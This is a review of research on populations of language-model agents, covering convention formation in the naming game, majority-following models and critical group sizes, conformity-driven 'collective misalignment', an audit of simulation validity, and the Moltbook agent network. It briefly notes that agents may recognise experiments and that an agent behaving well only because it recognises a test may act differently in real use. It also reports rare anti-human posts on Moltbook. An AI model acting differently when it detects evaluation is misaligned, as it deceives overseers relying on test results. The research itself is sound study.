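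### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play the naming game, which earlier researchers had used with human volunteers. On each turn, the program picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt included its last five turns, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a population, so no agent was told or rewarded to make the whole group agree.

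Most early pairs fail to match. Several letters are then about equally popular until one takes over and all 24 agents use it. This happened with all four models tested (three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement in a similar number of rounds.

Simple habits are enough to produce this agreement. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 repeated its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. The slightly more common letter matches more often, so more agents repeat it.

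### A preference that single agents lack

Some letters won far more often than others, although the letters are interchangeable and each should win equally often. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because single agents already preferred it. In other cases, groups favoured one letter even though single agents showed no detectable preference on their first turn.

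The two-letter version shows how such a preference can arise. The Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time on its first turn and 48.7% on its second, both consistent with chance, but 56.3% on its third. The difference came from how the model responded to particular histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore appeared in more successful matches, agents repeated it, and its small lead grew.

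Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that the bias is hard to deduce from isolated agents. That is true of tests that look only at an agent's first choice, but a tester could find the same asymmetry in a single agent by giving it an invented history. The bias is therefore a property of the model that shows only when the prompt includes past turns.

### Overturning a convention

The researchers then started groups in full agreement and added agents that always used the other letter. If there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched too. With fewer, the group settled into a mixture of the two letters. In earlier experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25% of the group. Among the agents, it ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2.

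The tipping point also depended on which letter the group started with. Replacing a letter that the model tended to favour took more committed agents than replacing the other. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing research in their training data. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the game resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that the best move after a match is to repeat the same choice. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

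In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models treated this as a game against one opponent. When several models were asked directly, they all answered that it was. Repeating the first successful letter forever works for two players, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. If the models were simply following a known script toward agreement, a few committed agents shouldn't be able to overturn it.

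The objection weakens the finding that groups converge, because very simple rules can also produce convergence. It is less relevant to the bias, since nothing in the literature on coordination games explains a preference for M over Q.

### Larger groups become predictable

To study much larger populations, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, replaced calls to the model with a table of probabilities. With two words to choose from and a memory of five turns, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories, so the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after each history. Simulated agents then drew their choices from the table. In smaller groups, the results closely matched those of agents that called the model.

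One study tested four models with pairs of socially sensitive words. GPT-4o agents initially showed no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them tended to settle on "African".

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the model's slight tendency prevails. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 56% of the time has only a 59% chance of giving more heads than tails in three tosses, but it is almost certain to do so in 1,001.

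The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse the preference of individual agents. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended toward "gay". For two other word pairs, large Llama groups never fully agreed.

This is a true effect of population size, because a larger group changes how each run ends. Some of the apparent size effects in OASIS and Light Society could instead have come from averaging over more agents. With 10,000 agents, every run ends with the same convention, so repeating a run may add no variety.

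### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) removed the points, the memory and the pairing in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*. They first posted the study in 2024, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026. Half the agents start with one meaningless option, such as the letter k, and half with another, such as z. The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their current choices, and asks which option it wants to support. The prompt doesn't tell agents to agree, and the program randomly swaps the two letters so that a preference for one of them cancels out.

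Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus all settled on a single option in each of 20 runs, after about ten choices per agent. Groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never reached full agreement.

The state of the group can be written as a single number,

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N},$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents supporting each option. An even split gives $m = 0$, a split of 35 to 15 gives $m = 0.4$, and full agreement gives 1 or −1. For nine of the ten models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option approximately followed

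$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The majority force, $\beta$, measures how strongly an agent is drawn to the option most others hold. At $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses between the two options at random. When the group is split 35 to 15, the agent joins the majority 77% of the time at $\beta = 1.5$ and 94% of the time at $\beta = 3.5$.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the way most others do. They have modeled two-sided opinions this way since the 1970s, according to *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), so they already knew when a group described by the formula becomes ordered.

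### From a majority to full agreement

A group stops drifting when the agents that choose next reproduce the current split on average. If they choose the first option with probability $P(m)$, their average opinion is $P(m) - (1 - P(m)) = \tanh(\beta m)$. The group therefore settles where

$$m^* = \tanh(\beta m^*).$$

For a small lead, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$, so the lead grows with each round of choices if $\beta$ is above 1. If $\beta$ is below 1, it shrinks and the group drifts back to an even split. At $\beta = 1.5$, the lead grows to about $m = 0.86$, with 93% of agents choosing the same option.

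Full agreement requires more. Even in a unanimous group, an agent choosing again breaks ranks with probability $1 - P(1)$, which is roughly $e^{-2\beta}$. A round of $N$ choices then produces about $N e^{-2\beta}$ dissenters, and this number stays below one only if

$$\beta > \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold, about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, from the size of the random fluctuations around $m^*$. Above the threshold, the time to full agreement grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Below it, the time grows exponentially, so in practice a large group never reaches full agreement.

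| Majority force $\beta$ | Where the group settles ($m^*$) | Share on the larger side | Largest group that can fully agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 50% | A handful, by chance |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 93% | About 20 |
| 2.0 | 0.96 | 98% | About 55 |
| 3.5 | 0.998 | 99.9% | About 1,100 |

The last column assumes that $\beta$ stays the same as the group grows. For most models, $\beta$ fell, while the threshold rises with $N$. The two meet at the critical group size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested.

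The evidence for the largest groups is limited. GPT-4 Turbo's time to agreement is an average of five runs at most group sizes, but it is an average of three at 500 agents and comes from a single run at 1,000. The figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from its measured majority force rather than from timed runs to full agreement.

A group larger than the critical size can still agree almost completely. The researchers counted any disagreement as a split, so a group of 1,000 with $\beta = 3$ is past its limit even though only two or three agents disagree with the rest at any moment. For some models, however, $\beta$ fell below 1 in larger groups, and then even the majority disappears. In one demonstration, the researchers divided 150 Llama 3 agents by opinion after each round of decisions, until the remaining groups were small enough to stay united. One group of 25 agreed quickly.

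De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 relationships. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) rightly urges caution about this comparison, because people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions. Each agent also had a complete, current list of everyone's choices, which no villager has.

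### Newer models and fitted curves

All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so their critical sizes are weak evidence about current models. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* repeated the measurement on six models in 2026 with the original prompt. To estimate what groups of any size would do, it used fitted curves in place of agents, as it had in its re-creation of Smallville's party.

| Model | Critical size in De Marzo and colleagues | Critical size in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* |
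|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (3.3 in the later study) | 30 | About 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | 80 | About 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 | About 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | Not tested | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Not tested | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Not tested | None |

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. In the later study, the limit is the group size at which $\beta$ falls below 1 and the majority disappears, while in the original it is the size at which full agreement ends. The difference is large for DeepSeek, whose $\beta$ stayed at about 1.9 at every size. DeepSeek groups never lose their majority, but by the original standard their limit would be only about 45 agents. In a group of 1,000, about 27 would dissent at any time. Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly, so they have no limit by either standard.

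The later study traces the limit to perception. Models followed a clear majority, such as 75 to 25, at every group size, but some became worse at following a narrow one as the list grew longer. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the number of supporters on each side, its majority force no longer fell as the group grew, and its limit disappeared.

So the decline has to do with turning a long list into a count. GPT-4o may be able to count the list but often fail to do so when the prompt asks only for its opinion. When it only had to report which option was more common, without choosing a side, its performance did not decline with the length of the list. De Marzo and colleagues also found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks.

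This also helps reconcile the two lines of experiments. In the naming game, an agent remembers five turns whether the group has 24 members or 10,000, so its task doesn't get harder as the group grows, but in De Marzo's experiment the list grows with every new member. So a designer who wants a large group to agree could give each agent a tally or a record of a few recent encounters instead of the full list.

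### Options that mean something

A choice between k and z tests conformity when agents have no reason to prefer either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with 100 pairs of mostly political opinions and nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The same curve fitted almost all of them after the addition of a bias, $h$:

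$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m + h)] + 1\right\}.$$

An agent with $h = 0.2$ behaves as if its preferred option's lead were 0.2 larger than it is. If the majority is on the other side, conformity and bias pull in opposite directions. A group can remain stuck on the option its members disfavour if $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias is smaller than

$$h_c = \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

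This limit is about 0.14 at $\beta = 1.5$ and 0.43 at $\beta = 3$. The majority force that lets a large group agree therefore also makes it harder for the group to leave a bad choice.

Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B show both outcomes. From an even split, they moved toward "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 started with "biological sex classification", the group kept that position in almost every run. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always came back to renewables. According to the formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma, about 60% with Gemini and 30% with GPT-5 mini.

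When the researchers added 35 agents that always supported biological sex classification, the 50 ordinary agents switched to it and kept supporting it after the 35 left. As in the naming game, a committed group can impose its choice, but here the group doesn't have to remain.

The researchers call such states misaligned, meaning only that the group holds a view its members would not reach from an even start. They also switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum in models that have it. Agents that reason before answering might resist a majority better, or they might count it more accurately and follow it more closely.

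### Agents that give reasons

In both lines of experiments, agents communicate only by choosing between labels. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) ran 9,600 groups of 32 agents on four small models and had the agents give reasons too. The groups discussed either competition mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements. In each of eight rounds, an agent sent its neighbours its position and one supporting reason. Some neighbours counted as friendly and others as unfriendly.

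Most groups kept their initial majority, but about 11–12% of those using GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5 9B weakened or overturned it. On mathematics problems, initially wrong majorities switched to the right answer more often than initially right majorities switched to a wrong one, so accuracy improved on average. El and colleagues could still describe the groups with a model borrowed from magnetism, but they had to give agents with the correct answer more influence than agents with the wrong one.

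Here, a sound argument for the minority's answer seems to have some influence, whereas in the experiments with k and z only the number of supporters can matter. On political statements, which have no agreed answer to pull agents back, discussion often moved groups to the right.

An agent's influence also depends on which model it runs on. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) mixed 12 agents running on a larger model with 12 running on a smaller one from the same family, and the larger model's choice usually won. Among three models of similar size from different families, wins were more evenly spread, with the models winning 39%, 36% and 25% of runs. A research group that mixes models to get more independent opinions could lose much of that variety once the agents start talking, if one model is much larger than the others.

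### Agreement without accuracy or cooperation

Groups of agents can also agree more readily than groups of people. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, giving each agent one participant's initial answer. The agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people did. When Shao changed the puzzle so that models could not rely on a memorized answer, agents that reasoned before replying agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

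Larger groups can have the same problem. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) measured how eight models revise their confidence in a claim after hearing from others, then used the measured rules to simulate groups of up to 10,000 agents. In the simulations based on four of the models, the group confidently adopted false claims.

Agreement also gets harder when agents want different things. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) had agents choose between red and blue, with half preferring each colour. For most of the open models tested, the largest group of agreeing agents shrank when neighbours could talk, often to a size no larger than random choices would have produced.

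De Marzo told Öz that the critical sizes do not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks". In an interview for Dolan's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (2026), De Marzo called majority-following "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", because it involves no division of labour and no reasoning about what others intend.

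Agreement is counterproductive in tasks that require agents to act differently from one another, such as Riedl's number-guessing game or dividing up the jobs in a village.

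## 2025: whether the simulated results are valid

The naming game and the herding test on Reddit comments repeat published studies of people, and a language model's training text probably includes such studies. Agents that behave like the original participants may therefore be reproducing a known result. Critics raise four further objections to simulated societies: the prompt contains the result, the agents are too alike, researchers check only whether the outcome is plausible, and they treat one run as representative of the whole distribution of outcomes.

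The broadest evidence on these objections is in *The PIMMUR Principles*. Its current version, from September 2026, audits 576 simulations from 350 papers.

### What the audit counted

The researchers searched four databases for papers from December 2022 to May 2026 in which language-model agents interact and show some social behaviour. They checked each simulation against six requirements, whose initials spell PIMMUR.

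| Requirement | Meaning | Simulations that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not just to figures from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents toward the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most models can't tell from the prompt what the experiment tests | 37.7% |
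| Realism | The study compares its results with data on people | 36.1% |

Only 14 simulations (2.4%) met all six requirements, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The percentages in the table leave out simulations whose papers gave too little information to judge. The researchers suspect that many of these would have failed, so they treat the percentages as upper limits. A failure leaves open another explanation for a finding that a better design would have ruled out, though the finding may still be correct.

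The abstract also reports that models recognized what was being tested 65.2% of the time and that 50.6% of the prompts contained instructions that fixed the result in advance. Both figures are averages of six recent language models' assessments of the prompts, and neither measures the share of simulations with wrong results.

### The model recognizes the experiment

The researchers gave the six models each simulation's instructions and asked what the simulation was testing and what outcome to expect. Three models then judged the answers. The 65.2% is the share judged correct, which ranged from 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 72% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most of the original simulations ran on older models, which might have recognized fewer experiments.

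In a pilot review of 39 papers, models such as GPT-4o guessed correctly 50.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. But the pilot used a different set of papers, which could explain part of the increase.

Famous experiments were the easiest to recognize. For bargaining games, 95% of guesses were correct, compared with 25% for open-ended agent societies, the category closest to Smallville. That category had only ten simulations.

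A correct guess also doesn't prove that an agent uses this knowledge when it acts, and Barrie and Törnberg argue that its behaviour alone can't show whether it does. A completely new game would avoid the problem, but researchers would have to invent one from which they could also learn about human behaviour. People have a version of the problem too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

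Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that some experiments can be spoiled when models recognize them. In informal tests in early 2024, they asked models about the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. Most models answered that they based their choices on existing research. Recognition is a weaker explanation for results that the literature doesn't predict, such as the preference for M over Q in the naming game.

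### The prompt contains the result

The 50.6% figure comes from having the same six models judge whether each simulation's prompts contained unnecessary steering. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% of prompts, while Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 27%. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human reviewers averaged 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often counted personality descriptions as steering when the reviewers considered them legitimate, so the 50.6% may be too high.

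One clear case is a study of fake news that prompted its agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. The study then reported that the agents' beliefs converged as they would among people with this bias.

Every simulation needs some instructions. The audit treats an instruction as suspect if the simulation would run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. An instruction to talk to neighbours passes this test, while an instruction to be sceptical of them fails. Whether an instruction is suspect also depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a general study of cooperation, but not a study of how selfish people cooperate.

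By this standard, the instruction in *Project Sid* for agents to keep their current subgoal is suspect, but confirming this would require running the simulation without that instruction.

### Five experiments run again

The audit's researchers reran five published simulations, first as designed and then with the faults removed.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Corrected design |
|---|---|---|---|
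| Fake news among 30 agents | No instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% believed the news at the end | 33% believed it |
| Friends and enemies among 3 agents | No list of who likes whom | 61% of outcomes were "balanced" | 34% were balanced |
| Telephone game in chains of 15 agents | No instruction to be accurate | Messages kept more of their meaning | Messages lost meaning faster |
| Herd effect | Conversation with peers instead of a count of their answers | Agents switched answers more often | Agents switched less often |
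| Friendships among 300 agents | Conversation instead of a count of each agent's friends | A few agents became very popular | The same pattern |

According to the abstract, collective effects "often vanish or reverse", but in these results false beliefs, balanced relationships and switching all became less common overall without disappearing. Some effects did vanish in particular cases. When the false news was about science, for example, nearly every corrected run had no believers left within five rounds. Herding disappeared in some configurations.

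The telephone game result came closest to being reversed. Without the instruction to be accurate, messages deteriorated at a rate that didn't differ significantly from that of messages whose senders were told to be as inaccurate as possible. The chain had seemed reliable because of the prompt. The friendship pattern, however, remained after the correction.

The experiment on friends and enemies is the best evidence that recognising the theory being tested affects agents' behaviour. The theory holds that relationships settle into balanced patterns, such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In the original design, agents saw a list of all relationships and often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the corrected design, they had to infer from conversation who got along. In that design, an agent whose two friends were enemies usually noted the conflict but stayed friends with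 both.

However, the correction also removed information. An agent that doesn't know whom its friends dislike can't balance the relationships even if it tries. The drop from 61% to 34% may therefore reflect both less recognition and less knowledge.

The herding test has a similar weakness. A conversation influences an agent differently from a count because it includes reasons as well as other agents' opinions. A smaller effect in conversation doesn't make the response to counts an artifact, since agents on a platform with visible likes do see counts.

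The researchers chose these five studies because their code was available and their designs had relevant faults. The reruns, which used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, show that the faults can change a result, but not how often this happens across the 576 simulations.

### Agents that are too alike

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which language models' choices vary less than people's. Two players each choose a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points. A player whose number is exactly one below the opponent's gets 20 extra points, so the best answer to 20 is 19, the best answer to 19 is 18, and so on. People chose many different numbers, with a median of 17, while language models almost always chose 19 or 20.

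*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* cites a 2026 review in which most studies that measured variation in behaviour found less among agents than among people. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) also lists insufficient variety as one of the method's weaknesses.

Too little variety can change what a group does even if the average agent is realistic, as in Riedl's number-guessing game.

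The usual remedy is to give each agent a profile, which is why 85.4% of the audited simulations met the first requirement. A single attribute, such as a job or an age, was enough to pass. The figure is based on what researchers wrote in prompts and doesn't measure whether the agents then behaved differently. Anthis and colleagues warn that demographic labels can encourage stereotypes, which make the members of each group more alike.

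Models imitate people better when given richer material about them, as the interviews with 1,052 Americans showed. Another option is to have the model predict how answers are distributed across a population instead of playing one person at a time. This may help with surveys, but it doesn't solve the problem for simulated societies, which need individual agents that can talk to each other.

### Results that only look right

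*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed how 35 studies checked their simulations. Fifteen relied only on subjective assessments, and 22 used them as their main evidence. In some studies, researchers or crowdworkers judged whether the behaviour was believable. In others, the researchers argued that the behaviour resembled a well-known social pattern, or had a language model grade the output.

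Using one model to grade another is circular, and models tend to rate their own output more highly. Approval from human judges is also weak evidence, because people without special training struggle to tell generated text from human writing. Closer measurement often reveals differences that readers miss. For example, agents' messages are longer, more polite and more articulate than people's.

Larooij and Törnberg propose a stricter standard, operational validity, which requires a simulation's output to be accurate enough for its stated purpose. For example, if a study uses agents to test how a recommendation algorithm affects a social network, the researchers should check whether the agents share posts and form connections as real users do. Evidence that the agents' posts read like real ones is of little use for this purpose.

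About half of the reviewed studies made some objective comparison with outside data, an improvement on older agent-based models. But these comparisons often covered surface features, such as writing style, instead of the process under study.

### One run, one prompt, one model

If a party takes place in a simulation's only run, it could be the usual result or a rare one. When an event happens in all $n$ of $n$ independent runs, the lowest probability per run that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

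$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The formula gives 5% after one run, 55% after five and 90% after thirty. It doesn't include the number of agents, because a thousand agents that influence one another still produce one party or none in each run.

Repeating a run measures the effect of chance, but not of arbitrary choices in the setup. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such choices in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Two agents running on GPT-5.2 played ten rounds, and the researchers repeated each version 30 times. All agents had the same persona, a strategic player whose goal is to maximize its own points.

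When the persona was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. More runs of either version would have made the estimated cooperation rate more precise, but the rate would still have depended on formatting. The same change made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2, so someone who had tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format didn't matter.

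Other choices mattered less, though it is hard to know in advance which choices will matter. Changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds usually shifted cooperation by less than 10 points. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, doubling the number of recommended posts from 5 to 10 slightly strengthened echo chambers, while changing how much agents could remember had no significant effect.

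A model can also change while its name stays the same. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, asked agents whether they would give part of their money to a partner about whom they had no information. The share that gave rose from about 60% to 93% within days under the same model name. The main effect kept the same direction, with agents in both periods giving less after a report that their partner had kept an earlier donation.

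Critics of such audits reply that every research method is sensitive to design choices and that testing them all would cost too much. Ye and colleagues answer that other fields have developed standard checks for this sensitivity. To limit the cost, they propose matching the number of checks to the claim. A study that only suggests a possibility needs a few, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that advises on policy needs the most.

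Small simulations are cheap to repeat. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of 100 agents that each have ten interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 model calls. With 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call, one run would have cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, and thirty runs about $150. Longer prompts, better models or a million agents would raise the price considerably.

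### The case for exploratory use

Anthis and colleagues accept many of these criticisms but consider the problems solvable. They argue that researchers can already use simulated people for pilot studies, which look for flaws in an experiment before real participants take part, and for exploratory work that generates ideas. A false lead does less harm in such work because a study with people can still correct it.

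Their strongest evidence comes from 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 predicted the experiments' effects with an adjusted correlation of 91%, compared with 84% for laypeople. Experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the studies for which they made predictions.

These experiments concern individuals' answers, so good predictions don't validate a simulated society, whose members influence one another. Using simulated people is risky even in pilot studies. If they exaggerate a treatment's effects, as those with only demographic profiles did in the study of 1,052 Americans, a researcher could recruit too few real participants to detect the true effect.

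Anthis and colleagues recommend publishing a simulation's predictions before anyone collects the human data. This would also address the problem of recognition, since a model can't have learned results that don't exist yet.

### When agents are the subject

Many of these objections matter less if the aim is to learn how the agents themselves behave. Their politeness, similar choices and knowledge of published experiments are then part of what the researchers want to describe.

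Wu and Xiao's donation experiment is useful for understanding agents, even without any human data. Agents punished a partner who had reportedly kept a donation, but an identical report about a third party had no detectable effect. The reaction to reports about the partner persisted across five rewordings of the prompt and appeared in five of six models.

The audit's researchers exclude studies that test only whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. That makes sense for the requirements about human-like profiles and human data, but they describe minimal control and unawareness as tests of whether behaviour comes from the agents or from outside, which matters for any claim of emergence. If agents are prompted to cooperate, their cooperation is evidence that they follow instructions, not that they developed a norm.

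When an agent recognizes an experiment, the main concern is now whether it would use the same strategy outside the experiment. Whether it learned that strategy from a textbook no longer matters much. An agent that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently in real use. Single runs are still weak evidence. Comparing populations of different sizes adds measurement problems, and on a public network people may have written some of the posts attributed to agents.

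### Checks for a claim of emergence

Readers can apply these checks to any report that a population of agents developed a role, norm, market or religion:

- Read the prompts, starting memories and rules. If they contain the result or push agents toward it, look for a run without those lines. If the researchers haven't published them, treat the claim as unconfirmed.
- Look for an isolated baseline with the same number of agents. If the pattern appears there too, contact didn't create it.
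- Give the instructions to a language model and ask what the experiment tests. If it answers correctly, look for a version in which the textbook answer is wrong.
- Count independent runs instead of agents, and check how many runs produced the pattern.
- Check whether the result survives a reworded prompt and a different base model.
- Find out who or what identified the pattern. A count of actions in the world's records is better evidence than a language model's label or a striking transcript.
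- If the claim is about people, look for human data on the same process. If it is about agents, check that the tested models and conditions resemble those in which the agents will work.

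## Early 2026: Moltbook, a network of two million agents

Researchers can't apply most of these checks to Moltbook, because nobody ran it as an experiment. The forum opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents write posts, comment, vote and set up communities for particular topics, called submolts, while humans are only supposed to watch.

Agents join through OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model a lasting identity and scheduled tasks. The owner describes the agent's personality in one file. Moltbook supplies a second file, which covers behaviour on the site and suggests topics, such as "share something you helped your human with today". OpenClaw runs a cycle called the heartbeat at intervals of four hours or more, in which the agent looks through recent posts and either writes something or stops until the next cycle.

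*The Moltbook Files* (2026) calls simulations such as Smallville the site's closest predecessors. One team wrote all of Smallville's biographies and chose its model, whereas thousands of owners chose the models and instructions for Moltbook's agents, and any owner could tell an agent what to post. Some owners hoped to make money from cryptocurrencies. Researchers can add posts, as the *Superminds Test* did, but they can't remove a component or restart the site from its first day. Almost everything known about Moltbook therefore comes from records of what its accounts posted.

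### Registered and active agents

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) reports over two million registered agents on Moltbook, but its data up to 8 February contain only 38,830 accounts that wrote a post and 18,285 that wrote a comment. On 4 February, the busiest day, 23,262 accounts wrote or received comments. On 8 February, 8,420 did.

One person with a simple script could register thousands of agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and it showed 1.5 million agents registered to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 per account.

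Press reports often missed this distinction. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* opens by describing over 2.6 million agents interacting "with zero human involvement", but later puts the number of active authors at nearly 39,000. It also quotes the security firm Zenity Labs, which described a relatively small network that probably looked bigger because of automation and multiple accounts.

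### Religion, government and money within days

By 31 January the site was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day. Agents debated whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a secret language. On 29 January one account announced a religion, Crustafarianism, with the words "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

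Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) give the most sweeping academic version of these claims in *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents over nine days. They report that agents developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organized religion within three to five days. They describe three phases, in which agents introduced themselves, then built institutions, and from the fifth day settled into a "stable society".

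These results come from keyword counts, which found 99,952 mentions of governance and 99,379 of economic matters. A mention doesn't show that any agent governed or traded. The phases also show only what agents wrote about, and the "stable society" starts on day five of a nine-day dataset, which leaves little time to tell whether it was stable. Crustafarianism did acquire five tenets and a lobster god, and its submolt had 153 posts and 51 subscribers in this dataset.

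Hostility to humans was also much rarer than the headlines suggested. Zhang and colleagues classed 9.9% of posts as pro-human and 0.5% as anti-human.

### Telling agents from their owners

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out who was behind the posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in to request a post disturbs the rhythm. For each account, Li took the times between successive posts and calculated their coefficient of variation:

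$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of intervals}}{\text{mean interval}}$$

An agent whose posts are 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours apart has a CoV of about 0.2. One whose posts are 12 minutes, 18 minutes, 11 hours and 30 minutes apart has a CoV of about 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Because the measure divides by the mean gap, it works for any regular schedule.

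The shares changed considerably when Li extended the data from ten days to fourteen and raised the minimum number of posts per author from three to five.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Authors with enough posts | 7,807 | 9,838 |
| Autonomous | 26.5% | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 36.7% | 29.9% |
| Human-influenced | 36.8% | 54.8% |

The revised figures leave out 82% of all authors because they posted too rarely to classify. "Human-influenced" may mean that an owner only suggested a topic rather than writing the text.

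The test can also misclassify agents that nobody prompted. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $q$ each time, the intervals between its posts have a CoV of $\sqrt{1-q}$. An agent that posts half the time scores 0.71 and counts as unclear, and only agents that post more than three quarters of the time count as autonomous.

A bigger problem is that a security breach took Moltbook offline, for 44 hours according to Li. An agent with nineteen intervals of four hours and one of 48 has a CoV of about 1.5, so an otherwise perfectly regular agent would be classed as "human-influenced". Li doesn't mention excluding this gap when describing the calculation. The 15.3% also depends heavily on the period measured. In separate periods of a few days, Li found an autonomous share of 9.2% around the peak before the shutdown, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February.

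Li's main support for the method is the shutdown. All agents lost their login tokens, so owners had to reconnect them. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But the revised version of *The Moltbook Illusion* also attributes the high autonomous share after the restart to scheduled agents returning before human operators. The length of the shutdown is also uncertain. The start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart, and Li, Li and Zhou's data show 19,753 active accounts on 2 February, when the site should have been down.

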